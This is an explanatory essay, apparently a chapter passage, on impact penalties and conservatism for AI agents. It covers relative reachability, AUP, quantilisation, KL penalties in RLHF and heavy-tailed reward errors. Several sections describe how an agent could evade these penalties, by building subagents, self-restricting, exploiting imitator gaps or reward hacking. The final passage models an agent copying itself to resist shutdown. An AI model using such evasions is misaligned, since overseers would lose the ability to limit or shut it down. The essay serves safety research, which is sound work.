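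Relative reachability comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest value of E[γᴺ] that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ = 0.9, the graph gives these values:

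| From | To table | To shelf | To broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest penalty is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state. It is 0.1 for the shelf and 1 for the broken vase. But it reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette would incur the full penalty with the first egg, and the penalty would then give it no reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

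Relative reachability averages the losses over all n states instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × sum over x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Moving the vase to the shelf makes only the table state harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or 0.033. Breaking the vase reduces reachability by 1 for the table state and 0.9 for the shelf state, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or 0.633.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

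penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises its task reward minus μ × penalty/scale. To apply this to the vase, use one auxiliary goal per state, which pays 1 the first time the vase is in that state after the action. Each Q-value is then 0.9 times the matching entry in the table above, and the 0.9 cancels. Moving the vase scores 0.2/2.8, or 0.071, and breaking it scores 2.0/2.8, or 0.714. Dividing by the number of goals instead, as Krakovna and colleagues do, gives 0.067 and 0.667.

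The scaling gives μ a definite meaning in some tasks. If reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal afterwards, so the penalty equals the scale. The net reward is then 1 − μ, so the agent never finishes the task if μ is above 1.

The future-task reward takes the opposite approach and pays the agent for what it can still do. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives

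r(s) = β × sum over i of F(i)·E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this would take from s, and β sets the importance of future tasks. Before the task ends, the agent receives 1 − γ times this amount at each step. With all three tasks equally likely and β = 1, the final reward is 0.933 whether the vase is on the table or on the shelf, and 0.333 if it is broken.

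This version gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, since uneaten food keeps more tasks possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state, and give the reward only when both agents have reached the goal. If the environment is deterministic, each task is then worth the smaller of the two agents' values. The reward becomes 0.9 for the shelf and 0.3 for the broken vase, 0.033 and 0.633 less than for the table. These differences equal the relative reachability penalties, and the paper shows that the two methods always create the same incentives in deterministic environments.

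| Measure | Vase moved to shelf | Vase broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability of the baseline | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Relative reachability | 0.033 | 0.633 |
| AUP | 0.071 | 0.714 |
| Future-task reward lost, no baseline | 0 | 0.600 |
| Future-task reward lost, with baseline | 0.033 | 0.633 |
| Largest change in the probability of a state | 1 | 1 |
| Metres between the old and new positions | 3 | 1 |

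The last two rows describe the states but not what can follow from them. Both actions move all the probability out of "table" into a single other state, so comparing the distributions gives them equal scores. A measure of physical distance can even favour breakage, for example if the shelf is three metres away and the pieces land within one metre of the table.

### The common form

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP as versions of one formula:

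d(s; s′) = sum over x of wₓ·f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over "sources of value", Vₓ(s) is how much of x the agent could attain from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference in Vₓ into a penalty. Relative reachability uses states as its sources and f(d) = max(d, 0), which ignores gains. AUP uses reward functions and f(d) = |d|, which penalises gains as well as losses. Designers can combine either kind of source with either f.

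Relative reachability takes each difference in reachability before adding them up, so a new option cannot cancel a lost one. Empowerment, an older measure, summarises an agent's control over its environment in a single number, the amount of information its actions can carry about the future state. An agent that destroys one option and creates another can keep its empowerment unchanged, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply.

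The parcel robot does much better under this kind of measure. Here its four outcomes are the states, and each counts as either reachable or not, however long it takes to reach. The calculation assumes that a delivery is final. The robot starts with all four states in reach. It keeps two of them if it delivers with the vase intact or if the vase breaks without a delivery, a penalty of 0.50, and one if it delivers with the vase broken, a penalty of 0.75. The average penalty is then 0.46 for the careful route and 0.58 for the fast one. Inactivity has an average penalty of 0.11, because the comparison is with the starting state and someone else may deliver the parcel or break the vase. The robot takes the careful route for any μ between about 0.87 and 2. Comparing distributions over the same four outcomes gave no such range or a very narrow one. If the robot could take the parcel back, it would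 take the careful route for any μ above about 0.71.

Designers still have to find μ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight while the agent is running. Its conformal methods, which tune a threshold statistically to control the error rate, give finite-sample guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could replace lowering μ by hand, which is risky. But a bound on a long-run rate offers little protection against an outcome that is unacceptable even once.

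### Dependence on the description

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty needed a long list of variables. Turner argued in the earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure* that bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and that impact is not about a list of variables. The best evidence that designers can avoid the list is that Turner and colleagues made AUP work in small gridworlds with only five randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

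Measures of options handle some irrelevant detail well. If the room with the vase also has a lamp that the robot can switch on and off, there are six states instead of three. Ignoring time, breaking the vase removes four of the six, the same two thirds as before. By contrast, adding an irrelevant coin toss halved the largest difference in probability.

Adding relevant detail to the state description can shrink the penalty. Suppose the description distinguishes 98 arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can turn any of them into any other. Breaking the vase then makes only two of the 100 states unreachable. The penalty falls from 0.67 to 0.02, although nothing about the vase has changed. AUP with random rewards has the same problem. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a patient agent settles in the best state it can reach. With three states, breaking the vase lowers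 the expected reward of that state from 0.75 to 0.50. With 100 states, breaking the vase lowers it by only 0.0002.

Because relative reachability averages over complete states, its penalty also grows more slowly than the damage. If there are a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, and breaking a second removes half of the remainder. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking the first vase and just under 1 for breaking all hundred. With one auxiliary goal for each vase, the penalty would grow in proportion to the damage, but someone would have to choose those goals.

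Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This would deal with the pieces and the hundred vases, but it relies on asking people what matters. The claim that the method needs less description therefore seems only partly right. A designer can leave out the list of variables, but choosing the states and goals still requires a judgement about which differences count.

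### A penalty on gaining power

Turner's post divides actions into those that use up opportunities and those that make more goals attainable, such as acquiring resources. Painting a car pink uses up few opportunities, while filling the universe with pink cars leaves almost none. AUP penalises both kinds of action, so it should also discourage an agent from gaining power.

The post supports this with a theorem about all computable utility functions over the agent's history of actions and observations. If an action changes how well the agent could do by its own utility function, it also changes how well the agent could do by at least one other. The idea of the proof is that a better chance of some history lets the agent do better by every utility function that scores this history highly. The agent therefore cannot gain ability without a penalty when the penalty covers all such functions, but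 the theorem does not show that the penalty will be large, or that a small auxiliary set will contain one of the affected functions.

Penalising gains helps most clearly with shutdown. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch. After shutdown it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which AUP penalises and relative reachability ignores. But the size of the AUP penalty depends on how many steps the comparison covers. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250. They suggest simulating several more steps of inaction after each option, so that the agent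 is shut down in the simulation where the switch still works.

Penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making improvements that people want, which Krakovna and colleagues list as a drawback of using absolute differences.

Naiff and Goel point out that power weakens reachability penalties, since a powerful agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep its options open. If the vase robot has a machine that turns the pieces back into a vase on the table in five steps, the penalty for breaking the vase drops from 0.63 to 0.26, or to zero if time does not count. Relative reachability does not penalise getting the machine. With these three auxiliary goals, AUP does not penalise it either, because while the vase is whole the robot can already achieve each goal as quickly as possible. AUP penalises the gain in power only if some auxiliary goal, such as owning two vases, needs the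 machine.

### Agents that build other agents

Armstrong's main objection is to "indexical" measures, which score a state by what one particular agent could do from it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he describes a robot that receives a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. To limit its power, the designers penalise any increase in its ability to get a red button pressed, compared with a world where it never acted. It starts eight steps from the red button, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that ability is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one, where the ability would rise to 0.9, so a heavy penalty makes the robot take a long detour.

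Suppose the robot can also build a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts. The penalty depends on how soon the first robot could get the red button pressed if it switched to that goal, with the subagent's program held fixed. The subagent can therefore walk right past the red button without adding to the penalty, as long as it doesn't take orders from the first robot. If it did, the first robot could order it to press the button, and that would count as the first robot's own ability.

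Building the subagent need not add to the penalty either. The robot programs the subagent before giving it legs. The program has the subagent do nothing until it observes that the robot is not heading for the red button, and then act freely within certain limits. The penalty is calculated as if the robot were heading for the red button, so in that calculation the subagent stays still. The robot actually stands idle, so the subagent sets off.

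The penalty still limits the subagent, which must not press the red button or otherwise change what its builder could achieve. This turns a rule against being able to do something into a rule against doing it, and makes AUP something like Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives another example, in which a robot can reach the red button only by learning to teleport. The penalty keeps the robot off the squares that grant this ability, but a subagent can step onto one and teleport anywhere while leaving the red button alone.

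The problem is worse if the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as AUP's does. Once the subagent is running, its builder does nothing for ever, so its action is always the same as the one it is compared with, and the penalty is zero. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, shows that this also defeats penalties on lists of variables. Those penalties still work if they compare the world with one where the agent never acted, because they then count all changes, including the subagent's.

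Subagents do not help an agent escape a penalty for losing ability when the baseline is a world where it never acted. If there is only one pair of legs and the robot gives them away, it can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalised for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by making the subagent obey it, but then it has kept its ability. Armstrong concludes that his argument damages AUP's aim of limiting power far more than relative reachability's aim of keeping states within reach. But relative reachability also has a problem with power, as the mending machine showed.

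These penalties depend on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower them by restricting its own future choices, even without a second robot. In Armstrong's example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can take the short route, because it can no longer turn towards the red button. In the extreme case, the agent shuts itself in a box inside a powerful subagent that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise.

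A commenter on *Stepwise inaction* replied that designers could detect the subagent by simulating inaction after each step and choosing suitable auxiliary rewards. One such reward could be given for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. A running subagent would change the state, so creating it would incur a penalty without anyone having to define a subagent. Armstrong answered that simulated inaction effectively compares the world with one in which the agent stopped acting just before it created the subagent. The subagent still could not press the red button, but it could learn to teleport.

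He also said that it is not enough for creating the subagent to incur some penalty. Useful work incurs one too, and creating a subagent that keeps later penalties at zero may incur a smaller total penalty than doing the work safely. The commenter had shown that creating a subagent can incur a penalty, but not that the penalty would be large enough to deter the agent. Another commenter, discussing the teleporting example, called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

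The argument requires an agent capable enough to build something that acts independently, predict how the penalty will change, and satisfy many constraints at once if the auxiliary set is large. Armstrong's examples show that this is possible in principle, not that present training methods would produce it. But penalties on power are meant for the agents most able to do this. Naiff and Goel add that, instead of building something, the agent could persuade a person to act for it.

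### Other people's options

All three measures concern what the agent can do, whereas people presumably care about what they can do themselves. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines impact in terms of people's ability to achieve their goals, but explicitly uses the agent's ability as a proxy because people's ability is harder to work with.

Suppose the robot moves the vase to a shelf that only it can reach, in a house with a small child. The robot's penalty is still 0.033. The same formula applied to the child's options gives 0.633, which equals the robot's penalty for breaking the vase. The child can no longer get the vase back onto the table, which adds 1 to the sum, or break it, which adds 0.9.

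Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, therefore reward an agent for the state in which it leaves the world for others. They use a set of possible value functions V, each of which gives the future return that someone could expect from a state, and a probability P(V) for each. When the agent's task ends in state s, it receives its ordinary reward plus a weight, the "caring coefficient", times one of the following:

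- the average of V(s), weighted by P(V)
- the lowest V(s) among the value functions with positive probability
- the average of min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

Using the average of V(s) gives the agent a reason to help people as well as to avoid harming them. The version that uses the starting state does not reward improvements. When there is no discounting, the future-task reward without a baseline is a special case of the first formula, in which every value function is the agent's own.

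They tested the average in a simulated kitchen where several cooks work one after another. In one scenario, the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen needs to be disinfected, which takes two steps, rather than just cleaned, which takes one. When the agent considered only its own future tasks, it just cleaned the kitchen, and the next cook could not make a meal. When it considered the next cook, it disinfected the kitchen. In another scenario, a tall agent that expected only itself to use the kitchen next put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook needed an extra step. An agent that considered others put the salt lower down, which took it no extra steps.

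Whose options count most depends on the formula. Suppose an agent in a room with six entrances finishes playing with a doll and must leave it somewhere for five others. If the formula uses the average value, the agent leaves the doll near the majority. If it uses the lowest value, the agent minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away. If it includes the starting state, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, since moving it would make things worse for one of the others. An agent that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll by its own door.

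A larger caring coefficient does not always improve the outcome. In a workshop with a single key, an agent with a small coefficient returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward only slightly. With a larger coefficient, it also carried materials for the next worker, and the average reward of the agent and the worker fell.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the agent the relevant value functions, or a small set of candidates, and had the other agents act only after it had finished. They leave open how an agent could obtain a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and warn that an agent with a bad distribution may fail to avoid harm. Another difficulty is that nearly half of the child's 0.633 in the vase example comes from losing the chance to break the vase, an option that few parents would want a robot to preserve.

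## Keeping the agent close to trusted behaviour

A designer who cannot say which effects matter may still know whose behaviour is acceptable. Human couriers, for example, very rarely wreck the recipient's house when they deliver a parcel. If a delivery robot's choices stay close enough to theirs, it will rarely do so either. The designer then compares the agent's distribution over actions with the trusted one, and doesn't need a baseline world, a list of variables or auxiliary goals.

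*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the trusted people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The agent still uses a utility function to favour the better options among those that trusted people might take, so it does more than imitate them.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "quantilisers" as a safer alternative to maximisers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser has a trusted distribution D over actions and a number q between 0 and 1, and it chooses as follows:

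1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until their total probability under D reaches q. If the last one would exceed q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept.

With q = 1, the agent copies D. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best action that has nonzero probability under D.

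Suppose the parcel robot's trusted distribution comes from human couriers, who usually take the careful route. One courier in a thousand drives through the front wall, which delivers the parcel with probability 0.99 and always breaks the vase.

| Action | Delivery | Broken vase | Couriers (D) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the wall | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
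| Fast route | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.990 |
| Careful route | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.698 | 0 |
| Inactive | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall chance of delivery | | | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Overall chance of a broken vase | | | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

A maximiser would drive through the wall every time. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so once in a hundred deliveries.

The guarantee follows from the last step. The quantiliser divides the probability of each kept action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under D. Write Q(a) for the quantiliser's probability of taking action a, and P(E|a) for the probability that a leads to some event E. Then

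P_Q(E) = sum over a of Q(a)·P(E|a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of D(a)·P(E|a) = P_D(E)/q

With q = 0.1, an event E with probability 0.001 under the trusted distribution D has a probability of at most 0.01 under the quantiliser. The robot must predict deliveries to rank its actions, but the bound holds even if nobody has thought of E. The same argument works for any non-negative cost. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts Taylor's result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantiliser is at most ten times that of relying on D.

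No other strategy gets more expected utility under the same cap, because the best an agent can do is give the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows. An agent that exceeds the cap for some action could do more harm, since all of the hidden harm might lie in that action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this argument to agents that take the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to people. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has probability zero under D, so there is no limit to the harm such an agent might do.

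### When the guarantee is worthless

Quantilisation protects against harms that trusted people rarely cause, but it can greatly increase harms they cause often. Once P_D(E) is at least q, the cap of P_D(E)/q is at least 1, so it doesn't limit the probability of E. The couriers break the vase with probability 0.14, so for q = 0.1 the cap is 1.4. The quantiliser breaks it with probability 0.39, slightly more often than a robot that always takes the fast route.

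It also gives little protection when the task needs an unusual plan. If only one trusted action in a million would succeed, the designers must set q to about one in a million for the agent to find it reliably. An equally rare catastrophe could then become certain without violating the bound.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two options that D makes equally likely, and quantilises each choice with q = 0.5. It can take the better option every time, and so produce with certainty a sequence that has a probability of about one in a million under D, even though no single choice becomes more than twice as probable. Quantilising the whole sequence at once would limit the increase in any sequence's probability to a factor of two, but the agent would have to rank entire sequences.

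Another problem is that ordinary behaviour may contain large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel. The quantiliser can multiply the harms by 1/q and lose the benefits. Carey's version of the guarantee takes account of this by splitting true performance into the reward U that the designers wrote down and a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k under D and never exceeds c, then

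true performance ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The last term covers the lost benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, c is infinite and the guarantee disappears. If hidden harms are unlimited too, only exact imitation, which keeps the benefits along with the harms, still has a guarantee. If only the hidden benefits are unlimited, either imitation or outright maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

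Even when the guarantee applies, imitation may look better than quantilising. If breaking the vase is as bad as a delivery is good, copying the couriers has a true value of 0.688. The quantiliser's guaranteed value with q = 0.5 is only 0.59, because the bound allows for the vase breaking twice as often as it does under D. The quantiliser's actual value is 0.694, slightly above the couriers', but the designers could not know this without knowing about the vase.

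Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car earned reward for being further to the right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving, and a pinball player for a score that it could raise by trapping the ball between bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these rewards scored well on them but badly on the true objectives. Quantilisers did better than those agents on all three tasks, but they clearly improved on imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

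Of the tasks Carey tested, the theory provided a guarantee only for Pinball. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

MIRI also considers whether an agent could escape the limit by handing its task to a maximiser. An agent that only seeks "good enough" results has no reason to avoid this, since a maximiser would probably achieve them. A quantiliser will rarely do it if the trusted people rarely do, provided that D gives building such a machine a low probability. By contrast, a subagent could evade penalties on the agent's own power.

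### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models usually use a penalty instead of a cap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a base model trained to predict text and use people's judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to maximise

E_p[u] − μ·KL(p‖τ)

where u is the score, p is the model's distribution over answers and τ is the base model's distribution, which serves as the trusted one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say the main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. They cite experiments in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

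The best distribution has a simple form. Define

p*(x) = τ(x)·exp(u(x)/μ)/Z

where Z is the sum of τ(x)·exp(u(x)/μ) over all outcomes x, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = μ·ln(p*(x)/τ(x)) + μ·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels τ and leaves

E_p[u] − μ·KL(p‖τ) = μ·ln Z − μ·KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on the agent's choice. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the agent does best by choosing p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as an update of beliefs, in which τ is the prior and the reward provides the evidence.

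Suppose the parcel robot could choose any distribution over the four outcomes, and treat the default distribution as trusted. With μ = 0.5, each delivered outcome has its probability multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, before the rescaling:

| | Default | Multiplied by exp(u/μ) | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered, vase intact | 0.10 | 0.739 | 0.377 |
| Delivered, vase broken | 0.05 | 0.369 | 0.189 |
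| Undelivered, vase intact | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.408 |
| Undelivered, vase broken | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

The chance of delivery rises from 0.15 to about 0.57, and the chance of a broken vase rises from 0.10 to about 0.21. Both delivered outcomes have the same utility, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and a third of deliveries still involve a broken vase, as in Garrabrant's least disturbed distribution. If this robot matched the careful route's 0.85 chance of delivery, its chance of breaking the vase would be 0.29, compared with 0.10 on that route.

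The penalty preserves the trusted distribution's proportions, whether good or bad. If the designers used the careful route's distribution as τ, only one delivery in 17 would involve a broken vase, however small they made μ. A KL penalty therefore cannot remove a side effect that usually accompanies success in the trusted distribution, but it prevents the agent from making that side effect more common among equally good successes.

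A limit on KL divergence is much looser than a quantiliser's cap. A 0.1-quantiliser's divergence from its trusted distribution is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. An agent allowed the same divergence could raise the probability of one event from 0.001 to 0.43, whereas the quantiliser could raise it only to 0.01. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios instead of limiting each ratio.

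The optimum p* limits each probability ratio if the utility is bounded. For utilities between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no outcome becomes more than exp(1/μ) times as probable, which is 7.39 times at μ = 0.5. This limit does not hold if the utility has no upper bound.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that all current cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model. Recipes published since then differ. DeepSeek kept a KL term when it trained its reasoning model R1 in 2025. That year, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models, because they expected long chains of reasoning to take a model far from its starting point anyway. DAPO's rewards came from checking answers by rule, which removes the errors of a learned reward model but not the side effects that a correct answer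 can have.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. Their results depend on how quickly large values become rare under the trusted distribution. A variable has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0.

Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. An error above a million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises this probability to 10⁻⁴ adds about 150 to its average reward, while its KL divergence from the trusted behaviour increases by only about 0.003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the same change would add about 100 to the average reward and increase the divergence by about 100 nats.

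The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, there are distributions with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof moves a total probability of c/t to rewards above t. This adds at least about c to the average, because each unit of probability moved gains at least about t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) times −ln P(reward > t). For a heavy tail, −ln P(reward > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

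An agent with such a distribution behaves almost exactly like the trusted one, but very occasionally does something with an enormous, mistaken score. If V has a light tail, this small change in the distribution barely affects V's average. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The formula for p* also no longer applies, because Z is infinite for every μ.

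If V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, the result reverses, and lowering μ towards zero makes the average of V as large as one likes. This can fail if V and X are not independent. In one example, V has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is zero when V is outside the range −1 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 2 when V is inside it. The error averages zero at every value of V, yet selecting for ever higher reward drives V towards zero, because the highest scores come from large errors on mediocre answers.

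El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the gap's distribution, where the gap is the difference between the goal and the measure. Because the two papers agree, it is sensible to check the tail in real reward models.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled texts mostly looked close to normally distributed, which would mean light tails, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A language model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They could not search all possible texts, so the tail may be heavier beyond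 those they found.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain the success of RLHF. They do not claim that training must end in catastrophe, because low-divergence policies with huge rewards are only one kind of high-scoring policy, and training may reach others. Bounding the reward removes the problem but can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to consider very large gains or losses. The parcel robot's utility is already bounded, so it cannot suffer catastrophic Goodhart, but the vase still breaks more often.

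### Trusting an imitation

The trusted distribution is usually a model of people, trained on records of their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping an agent close to such a model does not ensure that the agent behaves like those people.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005 because its data does not rule the action out. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is very good by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Quantilisation has the same weakness, since a 0.1-quantiliser could take this action with probability 0.05.

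More data reduces such errors in familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns new ones. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

- Choose an event E that has never happened but has a short description.
- For each hypothesis about people, construct another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly.
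- The second program is only slightly longer than the first, and the data cannot count against it, because the two have made identical predictions so far.
- The imitator must therefore give these altered hypotheses a meaningful share of its belief, and the agent can act as they predict.

If the additional code takes 20 bits, the altered hypotheses have at least about a millionth of the weight of the originals. An agent that waits for E and then pursues its reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits in total, however long it acts, even though the people would never have behaved this way. A limit on divergence can prevent this only if it is tight over the agent's whole lifetime.

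More data does not help much either. It only increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and pursuing it has a short description. Summing rewards is simple, but one term in the bound depends on the imitator's predictions and is hard to estimate. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, a language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviour very low probability, and the agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues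 call the results bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm that near-maximal reward has a simple description in practice.

Total variation distance, another common measure, would be a worse limit than KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent carry out any plan 1% of the time, even one that the trusted people would never consider.

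Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the imitator instead, so that it asks a person for help when it is uncertain what people would do. The agent then cannot exploit the imitator's uncertainty. They state the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version needs too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it. An agent that acts in a changing world might also have to ask often.

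### Penalising where the agent goes

RLHF compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in these probabilities can greatly change where an agent spends its time. Suppose a trusted robot opens a gate on its first step with probability 0.01, and an agent always opens it. For the next 1,000 steps, both behave identically in any given situation. The KL divergence between their actions averages only 0.0046 nats per step, yet the agent spends almost all its time beyond the gate, while the trusted robot spends about 1% of its time there.

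*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, therefore compares "occupancy measures". A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits, with later steps weighted less if rewards are discounted. The expected return is the average reward under this distribution, up to a constant factor, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under every reward function of states and actions. In the gate example, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is about 4.6 nats. Summing the action penalty over the whole run would also give 4.6, but that sum grows with every harmless difference in style, while the divergence between occupancy measures does not accumulate in this way.

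Changing what the penalty compares does not solve the heavy-tail problem. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* uses the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(p‖τ) = sum over x of (p(x) − τ(x))²/τ(x)

Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a very rare outcome becomes less rare. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ gives a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁰.

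The method assumes that the reward the agent sees, the "proxy", has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the trusted policy's occupancy measure. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another occupancy measure can raise the average error by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

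gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r

Any policy that makes the right-hand side positive achieves a higher true reward than the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising a correlated proxy yields a lower true reward than the trusted policy. The bound requires the error to have finite variance, but not light tails or independence, so it covers many cases where a KL penalty fails.

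It requires the correlation to be positive, and its guarantee covers the total true reward, not each side effect. If the parcel robot's outcomes are the states it visits, the default is trusted, and the true reward is 1 for a delivery minus w for a broken vase, then delivery correlates positively with the true reward only when w is below about 3.6. Below that value, raising the chance of delivery in the default proportions improves on the default, even though the vase breaks more often. Above it, the same change makes things worse on balance. The designers cannot know which case they are in without deciding how much the vase matters.

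## Making the agent unwilling to pay for a shift

An agent penalised for shifting the probabilities of outcomes will still shift them whenever the gain is large enough. Another approach changes the agent's preferences so that it gains nothing from shifting them. The standard example is shutdown, which an agent usually has reason to avoid because it can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running.

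Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it finishes its work and 2 if its operators shut it down early, at even odds. It can resist, perhaps by copying itself to another server. Resisting costs 1 in either case and raises the chance of a full run to 0.95:

EU(allow) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

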